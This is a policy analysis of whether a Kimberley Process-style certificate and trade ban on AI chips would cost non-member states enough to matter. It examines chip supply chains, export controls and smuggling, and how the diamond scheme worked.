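# A Kimberley-style certificate and trade ban for AI chips: would it cost non-members enough to matter?

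## What is the proposal, and what would count as costly enough?

Under a Kimberley-style scheme for AI chips, member states would agree to let the chips cross their borders only with a government certificate, and only to or from other members. The model is the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme, which has governed cross-border trade in rough diamonds since 2003. Its members commit to trading rough diamonds only with one another and to sending a certificate with each shipment, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Rules to Stop the Trade in Blood Diamonds Are Too Weak*. Whether the same two rules would hurt a non-member depends largely on how AI chips travel and how much governments can learn about where they end up.

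### AI chips and how they reach a data centre

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training AI models or running them in data centres. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reserve the term for high-end, data-centre-grade parts, which excludes the processors in phones and laptops. The same group estimated that about one chip in 400,000 is an AI chip. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses this figure to argue that controls could leave almost all of the chip trade unaffected. Developers link thousands of AI chips to train a leading model, so a single chip is of limited use for large projects.

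Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the processor to its memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Companies such as Dell, Super Micro and Lenovo then mount the chips in servers, and most of the chips are shipped that way.

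After that, chips reach customers by several routes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors that supply small resellers around the world, which then supply the final customer. Other customers buy from a server maker or from Nvidia itself. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, from its annual report for fiscal 2026, lists cloud providers and AI model makers among its direct customers, alongside distributors and equipment manufacturers. According to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, Nvidia expected to sell more than six million AI chips in 2025 and was several steps removed from the people who would use them. An executive at a server manufacturer told the magazine that checking every end user properly was "practically impossible".

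Governments restrict AI chips partly because the same hardware has both peaceful and military uses. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, lists cyberattacks, the design of biological weapons and mass surveillance as the uses that worry US policymakers. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes more mundane Chinese cases, including a university that has supplied a ship-design institute belonging to a state-owned defence manufacturer, and a contract for a facial-recognition server at a university for ethnic minorities. Governments also restrict chips because they want a lead over rival states in the most powerful computing.

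Chips are also the easiest ingredient of AI to withhold, because someone has to make and ship each one, and a regulator can count them. Anyone who obtains data, algorithms or a trained model can copy the files.

### Licences, re-export and diversion

The United States imposes the main restriction now in force. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has required an export licence for many sales of AI chips. An export licence is one government's permission for a given export. The US rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with US technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that licence applications identify the chips, the recipient and any intended later transfer.

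BIS has changed these rules several times, most recently on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the current rules. Exporters need a licence for three groups of countries, one of which includes China and the other states under a US arms embargo. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that chips will be sent on to China, though sales there to customers with a US headquarters are largely exempt. The rule covers some data centres abroad that rent computing to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) says this closes a way around the limits on physical shipment.

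The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted the world into tiers for chip sales. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, after protests from industry and US allies. That episode is probably relevant to any plan to divide the world into members and non-members.

Re-export means sending imported goods on to a third country. It is an ordinary part of trade and often lawful; a distributor in Singapore may well serve customers across Asia. Diversion means moving goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared or permitted, often through an unreported re-export. According to the CNAS paper, smuggling typically begins with a legitimate shipment to an approved buyer.

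US law applies to both stages. American agencies hold that "the law follows the goods", so a foreign reseller who breaks the rules is also liable. Enforcement is harder. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. They add that tracing a chip through foreign companies' books may be impractical unless the governments concerned have a formal arrangement to cooperate. A membership scheme would be such an arrangement, which is the best reason to think it could add something to the American licences.

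### A certificate with each shipment, and a ban on trade with non-members

Under the proposal, every shipment of AI chips between member states would carry a government-issued certificate stating that it met the scheme's rules. Members would not export AI chips to non-members or import them from non-members.

The certificates and the trade ban would each be weak alone. Suppose state A makes chips, state B imports them, and state C has stayed outside the scheme. With only certificates, a dealer in B could sell to a buyer in C without one, and the buyer would hardly care that it was missing. With only a ban, A's exporters would ship chips to B in good faith, the dealer would send them on to C, and A's customs service would have no record of whether the chips it saw leave had stayed in B. With both, B's government must certify any onward shipment, may do so only for shipments to other members,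 and must account to A for consignments that never arrived.

A certificate that covers border crossings can expose a false declaration, but even in principle it does little about a dealer who smuggles servers across without declaring them. This gap matters less for diamonds, because a smuggler makes money by selling the stones into the main market, where a member's customs officers can ask for the certificate. A smuggled AI chip can run in C for years without returning to a member state, so no member's officials get a chance to check its certificate.

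Unlike the Kimberley ban, which cuts diamond-mining non-members off from customers, a chip ban would cut most non-members off from suppliers. The rule against importing from non-members would affect only those that make their own AI chips and hope to sell them abroad.

No published scheme for AI chips appears to use the Kimberley name, so this report has to assemble the design from the three closest proposals. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would withhold leading chips from states that reject international safeguards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions and letting states deny specialised hardware to those without certification. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would track new chips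 and control their export.

These proposals differ over what gets checked. Trager and colleagues would certify a country's regulation of AI, which needs far fewer documents than certifying shipments but would not show where a particular shipment went. Under Belfield's proposal, member states would first give each chip a unique identity and record its owner and intended location in a registry. They would then make each chip's latest holder responsible for it, with random audits, and later require security features in the hardware. They would withhold chips from non-participating states only in the fourth and last phase. This order fits the argument above that a ban achieves little until members can tell where the chips are.

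### Easy to disguise, hard to make

The apparent obstacle is that AI chips are easy to smuggle. Dealers can relabel them. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men connected with Super Micro had arranged for inspectors to see dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. Dealers can also re-export chips through a company set up only for that purpose. CNAS estimates that setting one up costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while exposing it can take investigators years. Finally, dealers can split a large order into small ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so even a small shipment is worth some effort to smuggle.

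A certificate is vulnerable to these methods because they defeat document checks. Avellar and Grunewald rated ten ways of verifying chip exports and put checks on export paperwork among the least effective, useful mainly against offenders of low to moderate sophistication. Splitting is less of a worry for chips than for diamonds, because a stolen diamond is worth its full price by itself, while a state that wants to train a leading model has to bring thousands of diverted chips back together in a large building with a heavy demand for electricity.

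However, very few firms can make AI chips. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a set of notes on a draft treaty, lists one dominant designer, one dominant foundry, a single maker of the essential lithography machines and two or three suppliers of the memory. A record of each chip could therefore begin at the factory, whereas a diamond has no manufacturer to register it.

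Each chip can also carry a device identity, a secret key or code inside the hardware that lets it prove which chip it is. Extracting a well-protected key is much harder than peeling off a sticker. Modern AI chips already support remote attestation, which lets a chip prove facts about its configuration to a distant computer, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, notes in its case for tracking. CNAS agrees that much of the groundwork exists but warns that manufacturers did not build these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. A government that buys smuggled chips would have both the money and the access.

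Policymakers and industry in Washington disagree about how far chipmakers could go beyond verifying a chip's identity to verifying its location. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering for its annual defence legislation, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for "reliable verification" of illegal diversion, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called such mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could track chips, though they never put this in writing. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would bind exporters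 under US law and would not create a club of states, but it could give a certificate scheme the location check that paper documents cannot provide.

### Three measures of cost

A trade ban can be expensive for its target and still change very little, so "costly enough to matter" needs a definition. This report relies mainly on three measures.

**The price of a working unit of computing.** A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* uses it to count diverted chips. At the 2025 price above, one H100-equivalent cost roughly $31,000. For a non-member, the price of each working unit also includes the middlemen's margin and the losses from consignments that customs officers seize and chips that arrive broken with no maker to repair them. If a non-member turns to inferior chips that it can buy without restriction, the price should also include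 the extra electricity they use.

**The total computing a non-member can use** includes the chips it already owns, makes at home or smuggles in, and the computing it rents from data centres abroad. A certificate and a trade ban act directly on new imports and only indirectly, if at all, on the rest. So a scheme could stop nearly all chip smuggling and still leave the total largely unchanged.

**Delay** is how much later a non-member reaches a given level of computing than it would have without the scheme. It is a more realistic aim for chip controls than outright denial. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the aim of current US policy as slowing Chinese AI to give American developers more time, and says hardware controls alone are unlikely to do more than that. Belfield gives the main reason to expect some delay, which is that new chips arrive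 so quickly that a stockpile goes out of date within a few years or even months, so a state has to keep buying to stay at the frontier. Better algorithms work against this by steadily reducing the number of chips that a given capability requires.

The scheme can have a large effect on one measure and little on another. A buyer on a fixed budget who must pay 50% more per chip gets a third fewer chips, but a government that regards AI as a matter of national security may increase the budget. The scheme would then make the non-member spend more without holding it back. A fall in total computing can also cause little delay if the state gives its best projects priority in using what remains.

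The most important measure depends on the state. A country that wants AI for its hospitals and banks will probably look at price, and it has reason to join once the premium for staying out exceeds the cost of inspections and record-keeping. For a country trying to build the world's most capable systems, total computing power and delay matter far more. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that if American developers paused, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. Relative to that gap, an extra three months of delay would be substantial, but an extra two weeks would not.

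A non-member's loss should be measured against the restrictions it already faces. US controls already limit China's access to chips, so only the further loss caused by the scheme should count, mainly from stopping diverted chips that the US licences do not stop. For a state that can buy chips freely today, the whole loss would be new.

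## How do the Kimberley certificate and trade ban work?

The Kimberley scheme followed an earlier attempt to control diamonds by requiring certificates from only a few suspect countries. During the 1990s, rebel movements in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly by selling rough diamonds. In June 1998 the United Nations Security Council banned imports of Angolan diamonds unless the Angolan government had certified their origin, and in July 2000 it imposed the same rule on Sierra Leone. Van Bockstael, in *Why Kimberley Process Certificates Lack a Standard Format and Layout*, describes the first Angolan certificate as little more than a photocopied form that was easy to forge. Sierra Leone's certificate, released in October 2000, passed an examination by the US Secret Service.

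But rebels could get around even a secure certificate by claiming that their diamonds came from a country not under sanctions, whose stones needed no certificate. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation implementing the Kimberley Process certification scheme* (2002), the sanctions had neither stopped the flow of conflict diamonds into the legitimate trade nor ended the wars. The Kimberley scheme closed this loophole by requiring a certificate for all rough diamonds, whatever their origin, and by cutting off trade with countries that would not issue one.

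Negotiations began in May 2000, when the South African government invited diamond-producing and trading countries, the industry and campaign groups to the town of Kimberley. Governments and traders feared a consumer boycott, according to *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2013) by the KP Civil Society Coalition, the campaign groups that monitor the scheme. In December 2000 the UN General Assembly asked for a "simple and workable" international scheme based mainly on national certificates and agreed minimum standards (Resolution 55/56). Governments adopted one at Interlaken in Switzerland on 5 November 2002, and it took effect on 1 January 2003.

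A short text called the core document sets out the scheme's rules. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002), which made the scheme law in the EU, reproduces it as an annex. The document is a set of recommendations, nearly all phrased with "should", rather than a treaty. A state that joins makes a political commitment to write them into its own law. National customs services and courts therefore enforce the rules, and the penalties for traders who break them vary by country.

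### One parcel, from riverbed to cutting centre

Suppose a miner digs rough diamonds from a riverbed in Sierra Leone. A local dealer buys them and sells them to a trader in Antwerp, who sells them to a cutting firm in India.

Sierra Leone's internal controls apply before the stones reach any border. The core document requires every member to have a system designed to keep conflict diamonds out of its imports and exports, but it leaves most of the detail to the member. An annex recommends that governments license all mines and small-scale miners, register dealers, and require dealers to record purchases and sales daily and keep the records for five years. The negotiators made these measures optional because they accepted that mining methods and institutions differ too much for one set of rules.

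The dealer then takes the stones to the exporting authority, an office designated by the government. Officials there have to satisfy themselves that the stones did not finance rebels. This is the most important judgement in the chain because, according to the World Diamond Council's *Kimberley Process*, the first certificate always comes from the country where the stones were mined. The officials judge from paperwork. Researchers have not agreed on a scientific method for telling where a stone came from, according to the Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face*, so the scheme relies on administrative records to follow stones from the mine onwards.

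If the officials are satisfied, they validate a certificate, and the stones travel with it in a sealed, tamper-resistant container. The core document's annex recommends that the officials also e-mail the importing authority the shipment's weight, value, origin, importer and certificate number. That authority can then compare the e-mail, the certificate and the stones when the shipment arrives.

EU law forbids importing rough diamonds into Antwerp unless another Kimberley member has validated the certificate, the seals are unbroken and the certificate clearly identifies the shipment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Trading with the European Union (EU)* (2021) lists seven EU offices that can check this. Importers may bring a shipment in at any external border, as long as one of the seven verifies it before customs releases it. If the shipment fails a condition, officials must detain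 it and may not send it back, which the Commission considers a strong deterrent. If they could return it, a smuggler could try again at a port with weaker checks.

The importing authority must then confirm receipt to Sierra Leone's exporting authority, giving at least the certificate number, the number of parcels, the carat weight and the names of the importer and exporter. Under a 2011 decision by the members, the confirmation can be a paper coupon, an e-mail for each shipment or a monthly spreadsheet. The importing authority must also make sure the original certificate stays readily accessible for at least three years.

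For an AI chip scheme, this confirmation is probably the most useful part of the procedure, because the exporting government would learn from it whether a consignment had reached the declared country. But the Kimberley core document, which calls for confirmation "expeditiously", sets no deadline and no procedure for an exporting authority to follow when no confirmation arrives. With monthly spreadsheets, a missing parcel could go unnoticed for several weeks.

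When the Antwerp trader sells the stones to India, the first certificate does not go with them. The trader needs a new one from the EU and must first give conclusive evidence that the stones entered the EU lawfully, usually invoices going back to the original import. Officials may accept a signed declaration instead if the trader belongs to a diamond organisation that runs an approved self-regulation system. The EU office then relies on India's import receipt to verify that the parcel left.

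Indian officials repeat the arrival checks, and the cutting firm takes the stones. Many parcels end up in India, which cuts and polishes more than 90% of the world's diamonds and imported about 106 million carats of rough stones in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026).

### What the certificate states

Annex I of the core document sets the minimum contents. Every certificate must resist tampering and forgery, carry the title "Kimberley Process Certificate" and include an English translation if it is in another language. It must give:

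- a declaration that the stones in the shipment were handled in accordance with the scheme
- a unique number with the country code of the issuing state
- the dates of issue and expiry
- the issuing authority, and the exporting authority's validation
- the exporter and the importer
- the weight in carats and the value in US dollars
- the number of parcels in the shipment
- the customs code for the type of rough diamond
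- the country of origin, if all the stones in a parcel come from one country.

The certificate doesn't identify individual stones, and a description of their quality is optional. The core document defines a parcel as diamonds packed together that are "not individualised". An official can weigh the contents and have a valuer estimate their price. But the seal protects the parcel only during the journey, and these checks could hardly reveal that someone had replaced the stones with others of similar weight and quality before the exporting authority sealed the container.

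Each member designs its own certificate and tells the others about its features. Van Bockstael, who chairs the scheme's working group of diamond experts, reports that traders and customs agents have complained for years that the variety makes counterfeits harder to spot. Negotiators last tried to agree on a common layout in Ottawa in 2002, but discussion of the logo took up the time, and the logo then came too late to appear on the certificates.

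A digital certificate could solve part of this problem. GJEPC's *1 Billion Carats of Diamonds Traded Through Dubai in Last 5 Years* reports that the United Arab Emirates, which held the chair in 2024, developed a trial version, launched a platform called Verifico at a 2025 meeting in Dubai, and is offering it to all members. An authority that can look up a certificate in a shared system has less need to judge whether a paper one is genuine, but it still can't check which stones the certificate was meant for.

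### Origin, provenance and mixed parcels

Dealers constantly split and recombine parcels, because cutters want stones of similar size and quality and do not much care which mine they came from. The core document therefore defines three terms. The country of origin is where the stones were mined. The country of provenance is the last member to export the shipment, so for the parcel arriving in India it is the EU. A "parcel of mixed origin" contains stones mined in two or more countries.

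Suppose the Antwerp trader buys 600 carats from Sierra Leone and 400 from Botswana, sorts them by size, and sells 250 carats of the smallest stones to India. The new certificate must give the weight, the value and the other details listed above, but it does not have to name Sierra Leone or Botswana. Indian officials learn that the EU vouches for the parcel. To find out more, they would have to ask Antwerp for the earlier certificates and the trader's invoices.

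Even those records would show only that the trader had lawfully bought 1,000 carats and exported 250. If the trader had slipped 50 carats of smuggled stones into the parcel and kept back 50 carats of lawful ones, the totals would still balance. Inspecting the stones would not expose the swap either. According to an ODI case study, even the best diamond specialist cannot tell the origins of stones apart once they are mixed.

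A Kimberley certificate attests that a shipment of diamonds is conflict-free, and is not a certificate of origin. Before 2003, only mining countries issued certificates, but the new scheme also needed them from countries such as Belgium, Israel and India, which mostly export stones mined elsewhere. Some negotiators suggested a separate "certificate of legitimacy" for those countries. According to Van Bockstael, members eventually decided that all conflict-free shipments should carry the same kind of document.

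Critics regard this as a serious weakness. In *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance*, the Belgian research institute IPIS and several campaign groups object that trading hubs can issue mixed-origin certificates without limit. The trade publication Heera Zhaveraat reported that the great majority of members and observers at a 2024 meeting supported listing the countries of origin on certificates for mixed parcels. A list would help investigators choose which parcels to examine, though it would not reveal a swap like the one described above.

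AI chips are better suited to certificates in this respect. If a dealer splits a consignment of servers into ten smaller ones, the chips can still be identified, and each new certificate could list the chips it covers.

### The ban on trade with non-members

The ban is one line in the core document, Section III(c), under which members should not import rough diamonds from non-members or export them to non-members. It applies even if a non-member has checked the stones carefully and issued its own certificate. There is no exception for small parcels, and the ban covers free trade zones because the definitions of import and export include any part of a member's territory. Members later obtained a waiver from World Trade Organization rules for the ban.

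Each member enforces the ban at its own border. Neither the chair nor the secretariat inspects shipments, so the ban is only as strict as the least careful member's customs service. If one member lets in diamonds from a non-member and certifies them for re-export, every other member will accept them as lawful.

Section III(d) makes an exception to the certificate rules for goods in transit. A parcel on its way from Botswana to India may change planes in Dubai, or sit in a warehouse there, without the UAE's officials checking its certificate or confirming its receipt. The UAE must ensure that the parcel leaves unopened and with no sign of tampering. The exception saves a great deal of work at the main air hubs, and the unbroken seal makes it reasonably safe. It lifts only the certificate duties, so on a literal reading, the ban in Section III(c) still prevents a parcel travelling between two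 non-members from passing through a member's territory.

### Comparing one member's exports with another's imports

The last safeguard works on totals instead of single parcels. Every quarter, members publish the weight and value of their rough diamond exports and imports, and the number of certificates they have issued and received. Members that mine diamonds also publish production figures twice a year. All these figures are due within two months of the end of the period they cover.

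A working group then compares the figures. If Sierra Leone reports exports of 100,000 carats to the EU and the EU reports only 80,000 carats from Sierra Leone, some parcels may have gone elsewhere on the way. If the EU reports 120,000 carats, someone may have used forged certificates. A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation, such as a parcel that left in March and arrived in April. The production figures allow another check, since a country that regularly exports more than it mines and imports is selling either stockpiled stones or stones smuggled in.

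Comparing the figures is a cheap way to find out where to look, and it does not require one government to trust another's inspectors. But it misses stones that never appear in anyone's figures, and stones that a dealer smuggles into a neighbouring country and passes off as local production, because these raise that country's production and exports equally. It is also slow. A parcel that leaves on the first day of a quarter may not appear in the statistics for five months. This delay matters more with AI chips than with diamonds, since the buyer could have been using diverted chips for most of that time.

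All members met the requirements for reporting their figures for 2025, according to Webindia123's *Kimberley Process adopts four key decisions to strengthen global diamond trade governance* (2026), and the scheme plans a new statistics website for September 2027. Not all members filed the separate annual report on how they apply the rules. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) counts 54 such reports for 2025, from a membership of 60.

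### Where the controls stop

The scheme requires certificates only when stones cross a member's border. If the Antwerp trader sells the parcel to another trader across the street, no official issues or checks a certificate. The same is true of a sale from Lisbon to Antwerp, because the scheme treats the 27 EU states as one territory.

Inside a member's territory, the scheme relies on national controls and the industry's "system of warranties". Under this system, the seller states on every invoice that the diamonds are conflict-free, based on personal knowledge or a written guarantee from the supplier. If that guarantee is false, each later seller can repeat it in good faith.

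Sources differ on how thoroughly these statements are checked. The UK government's *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process* describes independent auditors who verify individual companies. IPIS objects that companies do not have to undergo independent audits or publish the results. Both can be right, because the core document describes the warranties as voluntary self-regulation. Participating companies may well have auditors, but a government can meet the Kimberley standards without requiring them.

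The scheme covers only rough diamonds, which it defines as natural diamonds that are unworked or "simply sawn, cleaved or bruted" (bruting is the rough shaping of a stone) and that fall under three customs codes. Polished diamonds need no certificate and are exempt from the trade ban. Stones cut and polished in the country where they were mined never enter the scheme, according to the Responsible Jewellery Council's *RJC Standards Guidance* (2013). In principle, a non-member with its own cutting industry could therefore sell its whole output to members in polished form.

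An AI chip scheme would have a similar loophole if it covered only loose chips, because most AI chips cross borders inside servers. Sales to front companies within a member state would be harder to deal with, because they would need no certificate.

### Who belongs, and how members decide

Any state that is willing and able to meet the requirements can join. It applies to the chair through diplomatic channels and describes its laws and procedures. A committee of members then advises on whether to admit it. A state does not have to be democratic or friendly to the other members. The Kimberley Process' *List of Participants* (2026) includes the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Lebanon and Venezuela.

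As of December 2026, the Kimberley scheme has 60 members representing 86 countries, with the EU counting as one member. The UK government estimates that members produce about 99.8% of the world's rough diamonds. That estimate dates from when the scheme had 56 members. Several countries have joined since, so the share is unlikely to have fallen much, if at all. Members are not allowed to sell rough diamonds to non-members, so a non-member has almost nowhere to buy them.

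According to a footnote in the official list, the "rough diamond-trading entity of Chinese Taipei" has also met the minimum requirements. This wording allowed the members, which include China, to accommodate Taiwan's diamond traders without listing Taiwan as a state. A chip scheme would need a similar arrangement because Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

The members meet once a year in a plenary, and the chair changes annually. India held the chair in 2026 and has handed it to Ghana, and Armenia will take over in 2028. A permanent secretariat in Botswana has done the administrative work since October 2024. Industry and campaign groups attend as observers and join working groups and review teams, but only governments make decisions.

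Members decide by consensus, including on changes to the core document. If they cannot agree, the chair holds consultations, but there is no fallback vote. A few members can therefore block a change that most others want. JCK reported in November 2025 that six members had blocked a wider definition of conflict diamonds. The core document does not exclude a member from the consensus on decisions about its own conduct.

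Reviews also depend on the consent of the state under review. Members are expected to invite a review visit about once every three years, usually by a team from three other governments with one representative each from industry and civil society. If there are "credible indications of significant non-compliance", other members can propose a review mission at any time, but the state must agree to the mission and to its size, terms of reference and timetable. The report goes on a non-public part of the scheme's website, and everyone involved should observe "strict confidentiality" about compliance matters. These terms probably made it easier for governments to join, but they also let a non-compliant government delay or refuse an inspection, and outsiders may never learn what the inspectors found.

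The KP Civil Society Coalition points out that members have never defined serious non-compliance and have few ways to deal with it beyond recommendations and technical help. The strongest is to apply the trade ban to a member. In 2004 they removed Lebanon and the Republic of Congo from the list, and both later rejoined. In 2007 they agreed on a procedure for suspension, which they first used in May 2013 against the Central African Republic. The Kimberley Process (2024) announced in November 2024 that the ban on that country's rough diamond exports had been fully lifted.

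## Did the Kimberley scheme make outside trade costly?

Exclusion from the Kimberley scheme seems to have cost governments a lot and smugglers much less. When a government loses its membership, almost no one can openly buy its rough diamonds, and it loses the taxes on those sales. But a dealer there can still carry the stones over a border and pass them off as a neighbour's. The scheme probably also reduced fighting around African diamond fields, although the best study of this may well overstate the effect. There appears to be no reliable figure for the discount on uncertified stones.

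### Governments wanted to be members

The scheme began in January 2003 with 63 would-be members. A committee gave them until 31 July to submit their diamond laws and a sample certificate, and the scheme then dropped 24, according to Other Facets' *New Kimberley Membership List Announced* (2003). Several had made no effort to send anything. That left 39 on the list only seven months after the start. In *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds*, Smillie (2005) called the first six months "very uneven" but judged that the system was working by mid-2003.

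The Republic of Congo's case also suggests that governments valued membership. Members removed the country in 2004, after it failed to explain where its large diamond exports came from, and readmitted it in 2007. Its government thought it worthwhile to rejoin even though its legal trade was tiny. The country reported mining an average of about 109,000 carats a year, worth $2.9 million, in the period to 2013.

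Mining countries had reasons to comply besides fear of the trade ban. Beevor (2024), in *A blunt tool for a delicate task*, a study of the scheme in the Central African Republic, identifies two. They want to protect the reputation of their diamonds, and to make it harder for rebels and smugglers to sell uncertified stones, so that more of the revenue reaches the state. A government fighting rebels over its diamond fields might therefore want the certificates even if staying out carried no penalty.

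### Recorded trade grew between members

Borsky and Leiter (2022), in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, tested whether pairs of countries traded more rough diamonds than predicted when both belonged to the scheme. The predictions came from a gravity model, a standard tool in trade economics that estimates how much two countries will trade from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them.

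When both trading countries belonged to the Kimberley scheme, membership made it easier to reach foreign markets and raised the value of trade. Poor exporters gained as much as rich ones, and both small trading countries and big hubs benefited. When only one of the two countries belonged, the scheme added to the damage war already does to trade, so countries with internal conflicts exported fewer rough diamonds.

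The second result is the closest thing to a direct estimate of the trade ban's effect, and it is in the direction the scheme's founders wanted. But a gravity model can use only the trade that governments record. If dealers in a country at war start smuggling stones they once took through customs, recorded exports fall even though just as many stones leave. Similarly, some of the growth in trade between members may be stones that dealers used to smuggle and now declare. Figures from before 2003 are also poor, with large gaps between what exporters and importers reported. The study is therefore good evidence that the scheme moved trade into official channels between members, but weaker evidence that outsiders sold fewer diamonds.

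### Fighting fell near alluvial diamonds

The scheme was meant to deprive rebels of money, and Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024), in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, tested whether it reduced fighting. They divided Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and recorded whether any battle took place in each square each year from 1997 to 2013. They compared squares likely to contain alluvial diamonds with the rest. Alluvial diamonds are a convenient source of income for rebels because rivers have washed them out of the rock where they formed, so people can dig them up with simple tools.

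The researchers used geology to identify diamond squares, rather than records of actual mining, because war affects where people mine. A square counted if it contained a stretch of river up to 600 kilometres downstream of rock that might hold diamonds. This gave 689 diamond squares.

Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how the gap between the two groups changed after the scheme began. It controls for permanent differences between squares and for changes over time that affected all of Africa equally. The researchers used 2001 as the baseline and treated 2002 as the scheme's first year because negotiators asked countries in March 2002 to start issuing certificates as soon as possible.

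| Period | Diamond squares with a battle in a given year | Other squares with a battle | Change in the gap since 2001, in percentage points | The same, without Angola and Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 8.6% | 3.6% | −1.1 | −1.8 |
| 2002–2005 | 3.8% | 3.1% | −5.5 | −2.8 |
| 2006–2009 | 2.9% | 3.3% | −6.5 | −4.0 |
| 2010–2013 | 4.1% | 5.1% | −7.2 | −4.5 |

The main estimate is the fall of 5.5 percentage points in 2002–2005. Since 8.6% of diamond squares had seen a battle in a typical year before the scheme, Binzel and colleagues conclude that the scheme more than halved the frequency of armed conflict there. The gap kept moving in the same direction afterwards, but after 2009 this was because fighting, which increased in diamond squares, increased even more in the rest of Africa.

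### Did the scheme do it, or did two wars end?

The obvious rival explanation is that the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002. Angolan soldiers killed the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi that February, a month before the negotiators asked anyone to start issuing certificates.

Binzel and colleagues repeated the analysis without Angola and Sierra Leone, and the estimate for 2002–2005 fell by about half, to 2.8 points. Their year-by-year results for the remaining countries show no statistically significant change in 2002 or 2003, and a clear one only from 2004. One would expect a delay if the scheme caused the change, since it did not work properly until the middle of 2003. But the results also mean that the sudden drop in 2002 came largely from Angola and Sierra Leone.

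The 2001 baseline also makes any later period look better, because diamond squares did slightly worse that year than in the previous four (first row of the table). Against a 1997–2000 baseline, the early fall is 4.4 points for Africa as a whole but only about one point outside Angola and Sierra Leone, which is smaller than the standard error of either estimate. In the later periods, the falls outside those two countries are about 2.2 and 2.7 points.

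Another of their tests compares diamond squares only with other squares in the same country and year. This removes the effect of anything that affected a whole country equally, including a general peace, and the estimated falls are 4.5, 3.7 and 2.9 points. The test addresses the rival explanation better but not completely, because rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone fought over the diamond fields. Peace would therefore have reduced fighting there more than elsewhere in the same country, with or without a certification scheme. None of the main results makes both corrections at once.

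Other checks support the researchers' interpretation. A second conflict database gives similar results. Leaving out areas suited to industrial diamond mines, where other mining reforms might have had an effect, reduces the estimates only a little. Places suited to small-scale gold mining saw no comparable fall in fighting, so the cause was probably not a general improvement in the parts of Africa where people mine by hand.

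The scheme probably reduced fighting near alluvial diamonds, but outside Angola and Sierra Leone the effect was likely smaller than the headline figure and took a few years to appear.

### Fighting can also move

Conflict may fall in one group of places because armed groups have moved elsewhere. Chang and Christensen's *Can Audits Shift the Battleground?* (2024) found such a shift in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a different scheme certifies individual gold mines.

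Congo's mine certification scheme grew out of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law that made companies listed in the United States disclose what they did to avoid buying minerals that finance armed groups. Congolese officials choose mines for inspection, and auditors certify a mine if they find no evidence that it funds an armed group. The mine can then export legally, at a better price than smugglers pay. Auditors make first visits to only about 2% of known mines a year, but they return every year to every mine they have visited.

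In the three years after the first visit, the probability of conflict within 10 kilometres of a certified mine fell by 8.4 percentage points, or 31%. But it rose by 1.9 points between 25 and 50 kilometres away and by 5.1 points between 50 and 75 kilometres away. Over the whole area within 75 kilometres, it barely changed. Chang and Christensen think that armed groups kept taking money from certified mines, but more discreetly. Auditors notice looting and gunfights more easily than a quiet tax on miners, so a group has good reason to move its fighters to the certified mine, keep the peace there and leave other mines less protected.

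The Kimberley scheme should be less vulnerable to this, because it covers all rough diamonds from nearly every producing country, so a rebel group cannot move to an exempt diamond field nearby. But the Kimberley study could easily have missed fighting that moved to places without diamonds. Squares without diamonds outnumber diamond squares by almost fourteen to one, so if every battle that disappeared from a diamond square after 2001 had reappeared in a square without diamonds, the share of those squares with a battle would have risen by only about a third of a percentage point. Changes of that size happen in Africa for many unrelated reasons. The gold test rules out a large shift to gold areas up to 2013, but not a shift to other places.

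### What happened when members shut a country out

The Central African Republic is the clearest case of an outsider's losses. The Séléka rebel coalition captured the capital in March 2013, and Kimberley members suspended the country in May. They confirmed the suspension in June 2014, after learning that shipments had continued. In 2015 and 2016 they allowed exports to resume from eight districts in the south-west, where the government had more control.

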